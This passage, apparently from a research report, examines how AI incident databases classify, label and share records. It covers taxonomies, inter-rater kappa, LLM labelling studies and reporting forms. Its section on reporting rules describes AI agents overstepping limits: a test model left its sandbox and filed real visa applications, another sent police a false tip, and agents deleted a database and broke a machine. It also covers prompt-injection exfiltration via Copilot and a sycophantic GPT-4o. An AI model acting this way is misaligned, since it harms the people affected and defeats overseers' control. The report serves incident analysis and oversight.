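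AIRO contains only the main categories. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), provides the details in 402 classes, including 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 risk sources. The researchers split the two because the main categories hardly changed while the EU was negotiating the Act, but new sub-categories kept appearing. They later added both to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group had developed mainly for the EU's data protection law. A company can now describe personal data and AI risks in one vocabulary, which should help if it has to comply with both laws.

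Adoption is still modest. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 121 studies that cite the two ontologies and found that 22 reused AIRO and 8 reused VAIR. Many of the others only mentioned them as related work. Research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs have reused the work, and two studies reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary. With so few worked examples, it is unclear how well the model would handle thousands of varied incidents.

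Lack of evidence is the harder problem for an incident database. Someone filling in AIRO's chain for the Dutch case would have to state which risk led to which consequence for whom, and news reports often do not give enough detail. A short list of labels makes it easier to leave these links open. An ontology seems better suited to the documents a company writes about its own system, and to the few incidents that investigators have examined closely.

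### Do several schemes prevent a total?

One objection to using several layers is that they give no single count of each kind of incident. For discrimination, the AI Incident Database's MIT layer has 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, while its *CSETv1 Charts* page shows 43 incidents with unequal treatment by race, 21 by sex and 12 by nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status. These figures cannot be added or compared, because the layers cover different sets of incidents and one incident can involve several kinds of unequal treatment.

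CSET's annotators labelled 13 incidents in public administration but found that only nine met CSET's definition of AI harm, so the total also depends on which definition is used.

Sidhu and colleagues reply that definitions and taxonomies should be treated differently. If two countries define "incident" differently, a company may have a duty to report in one and not the other, and governments eventually have to reconcile the definitions. Two taxonomies can coexist because they classify different things, such as why an incident happened and what harm it caused.

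This reply is largely right, and it suggests that the minister's problem comes mostly from incomplete coverage. If CSET had labelled every record, its layer and MIT's would each give their own consistent set of totals, and the minister could choose the one with the more suitable definition. The MIT tracker already gives totals for all AIID incidents under each of its four schemes. Having several schemes does prevent a single official total, but a database that wants one can choose a layer to supply it.

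Multiple schemes can also be built on the same framework. CSET documents how it adapted its general harm framework for the AIID, so that users can trace the changes and compare the result with other taxonomies based on that framework. An organisation interested in hospitals, for example, could add its own fields and still compare its figures for tangible harm.

The approach is spreading beyond incidents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT and CSET researchers have mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to several taxonomies. These cover risks, actors, industry sectors, stages of an AI system's life, legislative status and technical scope, and they supplement the document collection's own list of themes. A single hierarchy could not conveniently cover all of these. If incidents are classified with the same risk taxonomy, researchers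 can check whether the risks with the most rules also cause the most recorded harm.

But the distinction between definitions and taxonomies no longer holds when a law attaches a duty to a category. Sidhu and colleagues report that the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases. If an AI system causes a power cut and a hospital patient dies, the choice of category determines whether a report on day five is late. A regulator therefore needs one binding set of categories for its deadlines, even if it uses several others for research.

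## Who assigns the labels and how often they agree

A binding category is useful only if different people would assign the same events to it. If officials cannot agree on whether a power cut was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a company cannot know which reporting deadline applies. Disagreement also distorts statistics, since a total can rise simply because the labeller changed.

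People label the incidents in some databases, and language models do so in others. The usual test of either kind of label is to compare the answers of two labellers who classified the same incidents separately.

### Agreement beyond luck

The simplest measure is the exact match, the share of incidents to which both labellers give the same value. It is misleading when one value is much more common than the others. Suppose two people label 100 incidents as intentional or unintentional:

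| | B: unintentional | B: intentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unintentional | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: intentional | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. But two people who picked labels at random, each choosing "unintentional" 80% of the time, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labellers got beyond that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

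Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If the two labels had been equally common, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Some fields have values in a natural order, such as severity, where rating an incident 2 instead of 3 is a smaller disagreement than rating it 1 instead of 4. The quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the gaps:

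weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa squares the gap between two raters' scores, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a three-point gap as 9. A kappa of 0.31 means the average squared gap is 69% of what chance would produce.

Researchers often call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These words are only a convention. Moderate agreement may be enough for an engineer browsing for similar cases, but it is a poor basis for setting a legal deadline.

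### What people disagree about

CSET's annotators repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures to reduce differences in their labels. Paeth and colleagues report that this helped but did not remove the differences, partly because annotators drew on their own cultural and personal experience. Questions about the conditions in which the harm occurred also helped, because they drew everyone's attention to the same details. Paeth and colleagues give no kappa, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

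Intangible harm was especially difficult to label, and better wording does not help when the source lacks the necessary fact. For example, if a recruitment system ranks women lower than men, a news report may not show whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) had similar trouble with harm when they tested a reporting scheme for attacks on AI systems. Three of them labelled five incidents with open-ended tags. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of different tags they used between them. If one person chooses "data theft" and "outage" and the other chooses "data theft" and "fraud", the index is 1/3.

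Agreement among the three human labellers averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across incidents. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an incident could affect other AI systems. ChatGPT's agreement with the human labellers was lower, at around 0.55. The researchers concluded that language models should only support human labellers, though newer models have done better in later tests.

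Agreement can be much higher in narrower subjects. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which covers failures in the systems that run AI models for customers, used four root causes and a rulebook that two raters had refined after a trial. When the researchers labelled 31 incidents a second time, the kappa was 0.89. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and matched the author on every one. Both labellers chose legal liability for two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations, which could also have counted as model errors.

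A true agreement rate of about 86% could produce 20 matches out of 20. Both schemes also cover technical failures, and engineers working on their own company's outages have better evidence than CSET's annotators, who worked from news reports.

### How the MIT tracker labels an incident

Mylius, who built the tool behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, describes it as making two requests to a Claude model for each incident:

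1. The model reads the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and chooses the domain, subdomain and causal labels.
2. The model rates the severity of each harm. This time it sees only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

The tool also assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act and estimates whether the reports contain enough information to classify the incident reliably. It stores a short reason for every label, so a person can trace a mistake to the model's reading of the incident.

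In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot checks suggested the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Some ratings were much further off, sometimes because the reports were inconsistent or had little detail. Differences were more common for harms that require interpretation than for harms that can be counted. CSET's annotators similarly had more trouble with intangible harm.

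The severity scale ran from 0 to 10 at the time. According to the update notes in AI Incident Tracker (2025), the project switched to a 1 to 5 scale that June and tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions, so the 20% figure does not describe the current ratings. The spot checks also don't show how often two people would have differed by as much.

### Ten incidents, two reviewers, eight models

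The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) addresses that gap with a pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports of 10 AIID incidents, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. The sample had one incident from each of the seven MIT domains, plus a second from each of the three most common.

The reviewers' agreement with each other served as the human baseline. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each rating. The MIT team compared these labels with those from eight models. Four were versions of Claude: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The others were Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and two Google models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

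The reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. The MIT team suggests that differences in experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgement all contributed to the disagreement. The table compares the models with the human baseline before anyone changed the instructions.

| Taxonomy | What the labeller chose | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline |
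|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | A severity score for each of 10 types of harm | 100 | Several matched or beat it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so most clearly |
| EU AI Act risk level | One of four levels | 10 | Generally far below; four of the eight did worse than chance |
| MIT causal | One of three values on each of three facets | 30 | All comfortably above |
| MIT domain | One of seven domains | 10 | Most close to it; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
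| MIT subdomain | One of 24 subdomains | 10 | Those below it fell short by about one incident |

The models had trouble telling the EU's risk levels apart. Their errors were fairly evenly split, with 43% too high and 57% too low. The team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications in place, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

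This result is promising for a database with too many incidents for people to label, but 10 incidents are too few to show much. For the domain, subdomain and EU ratings, one incident changes the exact-match rate by 10 percentage points. If a model matches the consensus on seven of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The MIT team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The sample also leaves at least 14 of the 24 subdomains untested.

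The human baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds, because it measures how often reviewers agree with each other, while models are scored against the reviewers' consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's label twice. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven beats the baseline of six but does worse than either reviewer. For harm severity, the baseline was only 0.31.

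*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model with each person individually. The model and the people judged whether incidents matched a given question. The average kappa between the model and a person was 0.69 on one topic and 0.81 on another, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between two people. That test was also very small, with at most six pairs of people per topic.

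The MIT team also tested the new EU instructions on the same 10 incidents that had prompted them, and clarifications written to fix particular mistakes may not help with other incidents. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same weakness. After its researchers refined their instructions and used them again on the same 100 incidents, the model's kappa with their consensus rose from 0.76 to 0.97, higher than the researchers' kappa of 0.89 with each other. The MIT team plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tool's performance over time.

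The MIT team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how consistent its ratings were. Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Haiku had been one of the best models on harm severity, so a model that scores well in one test may still produce a different database on a second run.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on its page of individual incidents that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This fits the pilot, but the initiative also still says on its *AI Incident Tracker* page that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Until someone does, small changes in the tracker's totals are weak evidence of real change.

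### Three models and 6,639 security incidents

A much larger labelling exercise used the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, the software-security organisation. The list ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models, largely by practitioners' votes. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked the votes against 6,639 incidents, 6,297 from security databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

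Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each gave every incident one of 20 labels or marked it "out of scope". The labels were the ten risks from the previous edition, six new candidates and four narrower risks that the working group had merged into broader ones. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394, ended up out of scope. Many of these concerned other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition and hiring tools.

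Lambros and Wilson measured precision, the share of incidents given a label that actually fit the label. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to search text.

The models confused categories where the definitions meet:

- They mixed up vector weaknesses with the poisoning of data and models, a closely related kind of attack.
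- They mixed up the exposure of a system's hidden instructions with prompt injection. Attackers often do both, because knowing the hidden instructions helps them write a better injection.
- They had trouble separating misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and attacks that get past safety filters through images, video or audio. A deepfake video made to spread political lies fits all three.

Such errors distort rankings as well as searches. The incident data placed misinformation second and the experts placed it 13th, but some of those incidents could equally have gone under one of the two neighbouring labels. Lambros and Wilson correct the counts for precision and for recall, the share of the true cases that the models found. In its simplest form, the correction is:

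estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If 100 incidents have a label, and the labeling has 30% precision and 60% recall, the corrected estimate of how many incidents belong in that category is 50 (100 × 0.30 / 0.60). This correction does not help when an incident belongs in two categories. Lambros and Wilson also report a kappa of 0.20, but it compares the experts' ranking with the incident ranking, not two sets of labels.

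The human check relied on a single reviewer, who decided the correct labels for 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the models' votes and then with them. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, but the final label differed in only 553 (46%), so in at least 29% of cases the reviewer switched to the models' label after seeing it. Seeing the votes may have helped the reviewer correct mistakes, or the reviewer may have deferred to the models. A second independent reviewer could help show which happened, and Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one their study's central limitation.

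Other projects rely even more on people checking labels they have already seen. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had a model give each news article about an AI incident up to five labels for the response to the incident. They reviewed 300 labelled articles but did not report an agreement score. They note that different instructions changed the share of each label by only 1 to 3%. These shares can stay stable even when many individual labels are wrong, if the mistakes cancel out.

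### Do labellers agree more on trees or on facets?

None of these studies directly tested trees against facets by having the same people label the same incidents with both, using a tree and facets that draw the same distinctions. The MIT pilot comes closest, because both reviewers and all the models applied a faceted scheme (the causal taxonomy) and a hierarchical one (domains and subdomains) to the same incidents. The models did best against the human baseline on the facets, but for several reasons this is only weak evidence for faceted classification.

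The facets had fewer values, so chance matches were more likely. A labeller choosing at random would match another about 33% of the time with three values, 14% with seven and 4% with 24. The MIT team scored these taxonomies by exact match, which does not correct for chance. The team also measured ease by the models' margin over the human baseline, so a taxonomy on which the reviewers often disagreed would look easier for the models.

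The scoring also gave the facets an advantage because it counted each of the three causal answers separately. The facets have 27 possible combinations, about as many as the 24 subdomains, so a fairer comparison would count a causal label as correct only if all three values matched. If a model is right 90% of the time on each facet and its errors are independent, it gets all three right about 73% of the time.

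The timing facet may have been almost too easy to label. News reports mostly cover AI systems that people are already using, so nearly every incident is likely to belong under "after deployment". Labellers who always chose that value would agree almost perfectly without learning anything about the incidents.

A short list of categories does not guarantee agreement either. EU risk level had only four values and was the hardest taxonomy for the models until the MIT team clarified the instructions. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), researchers had a panel of language models label failures of AI agents using two lists of categories. When the labels were grouped into the same broad areas, those from a list of 29 categories that the researchers' method had derived from the data agreed with an expert's labels more (kappa 0.682) than those from a hand-made list of 20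 (0.516). Choosing the categories well apparently mattered more than keeping the list short.

Labellers may still agree less at the deeper levels of a tree. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) tested taxonomies that language models had made for software engineering, and agreement fell at the lower levels, especially for one of the two methods. Labellers agreed more when categories were clear and overlapped less, and when they could match a category to words in the text instead of inferring the type of error from program code. If incident reports work the same way, labellers will agree more often on a field such as country or industry than on a cause, whether the scheme is a tree or a set of facets.

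The best argument for facets is the types of mistake made in labelling. In the OWASP study, three labels suited the deepfake video because each described a different aspect of it. "Misinformation" describes the content, "weaponised" abuse describes the purpose, and getting past a filter with video describes the method. With a separate field for each, two labellers could record all three instead of disagreeing about which was most important.

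In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the risks in the MIT repository by domain. Its labels matched the MIT researchers' own in 83% of cases. Many of the mismatches were risks that fitted more than one domain. One was AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data, which GPT-4o put under misinformation and the MIT researchers put under discrimination.

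Allowing several domains per record would remove some of these disagreements while keeping the tree structure. In the pilot, the models had to choose a single category in each taxonomy, but the MIT team is considering having them score how relevant each of the seven domains is. Labellers could then disagree instead about how relevant a domain must be to count.

Facets do not help when labellers interpret the same question differently. It was unclear who caused the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and it is debatable who acted in almost a quarter of the Agent Incident Registry's records. Every extra facet also gives labellers another chance to disagree.

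A direct test would need far more than 10 incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% agreement, researchers would need about 290 incidents for each scheme, or probably fewer if they used the same incidents for both. They could draw on *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which labels incidents from multilingual news by entity, intent, time, risk level, domain and subdomain. They would also need to measure how many relevant incidents people find with each scheme, because labellers can agree perfectly on a category that people wouldn't think to search.

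## What reporting forms ask for and how databases share records

A labeller can classify only the facts that somebody has written down. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misread a stop sign. A form with fields only for the event, the harm and the general technical cause could record both as a collision that caused an injury in conditions the system had not met in training. An engineer working on stop signs would then be unable to search for the second accident, and no later taxonomy could separate the two unless the written description mentioned the sign.

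The designer of a reporting form chooses its questions and so decides which labels will be possible, while editors who work from news stories depend on what journalists chose to ask.

### How the OECD cut 88 criteria to 29

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a form that any country could adopt. They collected 88 candidate criteria, in eight groups, from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, AIID, AIM, and an OECD portal where governments post product recalls. They kept ten because each appeared in at least three of the four sources, and another 19 because they added important details the ten lacked.

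| Group | Candidates | Kept | What the kept fields cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's link to the incident, submitter, date, country, supporting material, system name, organisations |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, wrongful or unintended use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, human rights, relevant OECD principles |
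| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Whether training data played a part |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Whether the model played a part, usage rights, interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | The system's task and its autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |
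| Total | 88 | 29 | |

Technical criteria were cut most heavily. Of the 25 candidates about data and models, four remain, and all four are optional. This is partly due to the selection rule. Recall notices and news summaries seldom describe training data, so a criterion about it was unlikely to appear in three of the four sources.

Seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional. A complete report could therefore lack the details needed to distinguish two delivery-robot crashes in Chicago. The description will often contain them, but matching software would have to extract them from prose. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, since anyone may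 submit a report. They could have made the date mandatory and let reporters who didn't know it answer "unknown".

The design is mainly faceted. Thirteen fields let the submitter choose several values, two allow one choice, six are checkboxes, and the remaining eight take text, files or a date. The eight groups are only headings, and no answer in one group determines the questions in another. Small trees appear inside some fields. The field for the AI system's link to the incident, for example, has two branches:

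- **Direct:** the system was the main cause, contributed to the incident, or failed to act.
- **Indirect:** the incident involved overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, or a failure to comply with the law.

Human error has subcategories for errors by developers, operators and users. Submitters can tick several categories.

Two fields are likely to cause problems. Severity is an ordered scale from "hazard" to "disaster", but submitters can select more than one value, so one report could be labeled both. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single category that covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Submitters can explain which they mean in a text box, but a count of the labels would combine the two kinds of case.

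### What the law asks for

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems from two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not cover it directly. But the postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect on Annex III systems before that date.

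The form is also unsettled. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a template from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Later that November, the Commission's Omnibus proposal listed the guidance as still under preparation, and Sidhu and colleagues still described the templates as drafts in mid-2026.

The draft has fields for the product's EU database number, serial or batch number and software version, and separate fields for when the incident started, ended and was detected. It also has short questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and the company can leave the definitive cause to a final report. Sidhu and colleagues find that the draft covers the people affected more narrowly than the OECD's form because it concentrates on users. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the people harmed were families,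 not the officials who used the system.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The statute requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Such a report works as an early warning, but a researcher could not learn much from it about causes.

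The US federal government began building its own reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had left its practice environment. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose such incidents, though its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). In mid-October the task force was still developing the process (MeriTalk 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*), and its recommendations are due by the start of February 2027.

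*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines near misses separately.

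To apply this definition, a labeller has to know whether anyone told the agent to act. The OECD's form has no field for that. The visa applications could go under "direct cause", but that category is for malfunctions and erroneous outputs, and would also cover a car that misread a road sign.

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why incident records need more than one date. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of this in early October. The OECD's single date field, for the first known occurrence, would hold only the July date. From that date alone, a regulator could not tell that detection took about two months and notification took much less, or check whether a company met a deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does.

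### What agent incidents need

Ezell and colleagues start by asking, as an investigator would, why an agent did what it did. They distinguish system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the user's request and available tools; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands or mishandles something. For each, they identify the information that would confirm or rule it out, and they separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case investigators need it.

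| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning, with times and session identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, evaluation results, records of every change |
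| Tools | Which tools and versions, what actions they allow, what access they require | What the agent did with each tool, how it obtained access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a specially written email extract private data, but public accounts do not explain why the assistant obeyed the email's hidden commands. It may have mistaken them for the user's own, or it may have recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway, and the remedies could differ. Logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning would help investigators determine which happened, though that reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

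AIID, AIM and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, do not hold this information because they rely on public reports and voluntary submissions. Developers do hold it, but each sees only its own systems and has little reason to publish. Ezell and colleagues therefore want governments to collect it, because governments can require the details and compare companies.

The OECD's form has only a general scale of autonomy and doesn't ask about an AI agent's tools or access rights. In one incident, a user asked an agent to find and connect to a computer on a home network, and the agent then changed the system until the machine was unusable. Whether the agent could change system files without asking matters more for prevention than the industry in which the incident happened.

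Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its rules. Some approved customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. If a customer's agent did something harmful in July and nobody noticed until late September, the default period would have passed. A regulator could add a question to its reporting form later, but that would not recover the deleted logs. Keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy, because they can contain private conversations and removing names does not always prevent someone from identifying the people in them.

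### A form that expects to be incomplete

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that a company can use for initial, follow-up and final reports on an incident, all under the same identifier. The company marks each of the start, detection and end dates as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". It describes what the system did in one field, with an instruction to avoid causes, and lists suspected contributing factors in another.

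This arrangement suits the way companies learn about failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause was unclear even to OpenAI, which later suggested that several changes had combined to produce the problem, though each had seemed beneficial. If a form had required a root cause on the first day, OpenAI would have had to guess.

The template repeats its section on the AI system for each system involved, which would help with failures that pass from one agent to another. The fields for the model's name and version are starred, which appears to mean they are compulsory, but those for autonomy, connections to outside tools, and known safeguards are not. A patient harmed by a hospital's software would be unlikely to know the version number, and that field has no "unknown" box. The template also defines the end date as the day the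 system returned to normal. By that definition, the Dutch scandal would have ended when the software was corrected, although many families were still in debt.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene argue that existing databases are too coarse and too varied in structure for consistent analysis, and they propose a schema that adds fields for severity, causes and harms. The main difficulty, as with the OECD's form, is that standard fields make records comparable only if the people filling them in have the facts.

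### Moving a record between databases

Two databases can exchange records reliably if they share some fields with the same meaning, give each record a permanent identifier, store the data in a machine-readable format, and have a table that matches one database's categories to the other's.

Identifiers are the simplest part of sharing records. The deletion of Replit's database is number 1152 in AIID and AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry. A table that pairs the two identifiers lets software combine AIID's reports with the registry's facts about the agent and count the event once. The Copilot flaw has a CVE number, so anyone can connect its registry record to Microsoft's advisory.

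A record's identifier must still work after corrections. Kumar and colleagues never reuse an identifier, and when they merge two records, the superseded number becomes an alias for the surviving record, so old citations still work. They also keep a fixed, dated copy of the registry for published statistics, because the live version changes every week. The OECD's form has no field for another database's number. A submitter could put one under additional information, but software might miss it there.

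Databases need a machine-readable format as well as shared field names. If one database stores a date as "summer 2025" and another as "2025-07-18", software cannot reliably compare them. Sidhu and colleagues want reports to be exportable in machine-readable formats so that researchers can add more detailed labels later, which also requires exporting the original text with the labels.

### What a crosswalk loses

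To map the registry to OWASP's list of ten agent risks, Kumar and colleagues wrote down the minimum evidence required for each risk and applied these rules to all 487 records. They mapped 451 records and marked the other 36 as out of scope. Most of those 36 were failures of perception or planning in systems that are not generative AI.

Of the mapped records, 271 kept at least one label that a curator had assigned, 175 (39%) got theirs from the rules alone, and five needed an explicit exception. The rules use the registry's structured fields first, and titles or notes only where those fields are insufficient, so a gap in the form affects the crosswalk. For example, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" applies if an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges, while "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers abuse of the privileges themselves. The registry's field for tool access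 is "unknown" in every record, so the choice between these labels often depends on how a source described the event.

In the mapping, 350 of the 451 records also have more than one code, so a database that accepted only one code per record would have to discard 513 of the 964 codes.

The mapping also does not work in reverse. OWASP's "Rogue Agents" covers both agents that act harmfully outside their intended scope and agents that an attacker operates. The registry separates these cases, but someone who received only the OWASP code could not. They also could not tell which cases were control incidents under the federal definition, which excludes actions that an attacker directed.

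Even short lists of everyday terms do not always match. The table compares the types of harm in the OECD's form with those in the template from Sidhu and colleagues.

| OECD form | Proposed template | Result of converting |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, psychological, reputational, environmental | The same four | Direct match |
| Economic or property | Financial | Damage to property may not fit |
| Human or fundamental rights | Discrimination or bias; privacy violation | The label alone does not show which applies, and some rights violations are neither |
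| Public interest or critical infrastructure | None | Becomes "other" |

Converting in the opposite direction is easier, since discrimination and privacy can both go under rights, but the distinction between them is lost. In general, a crosswalk can turn detailed categories into broad ones, but splitting broad categories into detailed ones requires rereading the reports.

The OECD's combined category for overreliance and misuse would cause larger errors in a crosswalk to the MIT causal taxonomy, which separates intentional from unintentional risks. If 70 of 100 records with that label concern overreliance, converting all 100 to "unintentional" would misclassify 30, and converting all 100 to "intentional" would misclassify 70. Splitting them correctly would require going back to the reports. A crosswalk should therefore state whether each match is exact, broader or narrower, as the web standard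 SKOS allows, so that software can exclude uncertain conversions from counts.

### Long forms and short cores

The argument for a long mandatory form is that reporters can leave optional fields blank. If they fill in each of four optional fields half the time, independently, only one report in 16 will have all four. Analysts who need all four fields to study a question, such as whether agents with broad permissions and no human approval cause more damage, would then have only a small and probably unrepresentative group of reports. Companies might also skip the fields that embarrass them.

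But those filing a report may not know the answer to a compulsory question. A company with two days to report may not know the cause of an incident, and a member of the public may never know which model was involved. Reports from both groups matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A long form would discourage some people from reporting and lead others to guess.

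A short core with extensions seems better, provided that some extensions are mandatory. The core could cover the description, the dates of occurrence and detection, the place, the system, the harm and an identifier, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Further questions could depend on the case and the reporter. If an AI agent was involved, a developer would have to describe its tools, permissions and safeguards in a follow-up report, but a user would not. The OECD's form already records whether the submitter works for the developer, uses the system or suffered the harm, so software could use that answer to choose the questions. Perset and colleagues suggest extra guidelines for people with privileged access.

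Companies could still answer "unknown" too readily, but an authority would at least see when a company repeatedly gave that answer to the same question, and could ask for the logs. If an optional field is left empty, the authority has no grounds to object.

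## What the records can be used to count

Even if every company filled in a good reporting form completely, a rising number of records would not show that AI was becoming more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by a Stanford University institute, reports that the AIID's yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022 and has more than tripled since. But in a survey of businesses included in the same review, the share reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, though among the organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

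### Three causes of a rising count

The number of records depends on how much people use AI (exposure), how often that use does harm, and how many of the harms reach the database:

records = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose a chatbot has the following two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
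| Harms | 100 | 150 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Records | 10 | 30 |

Records have tripled and harms have risen by half, but each conversation is half as dangerous as before. Someone who sees only the last row cannot tell this case from one in which the chatbot became three times as dangerous.

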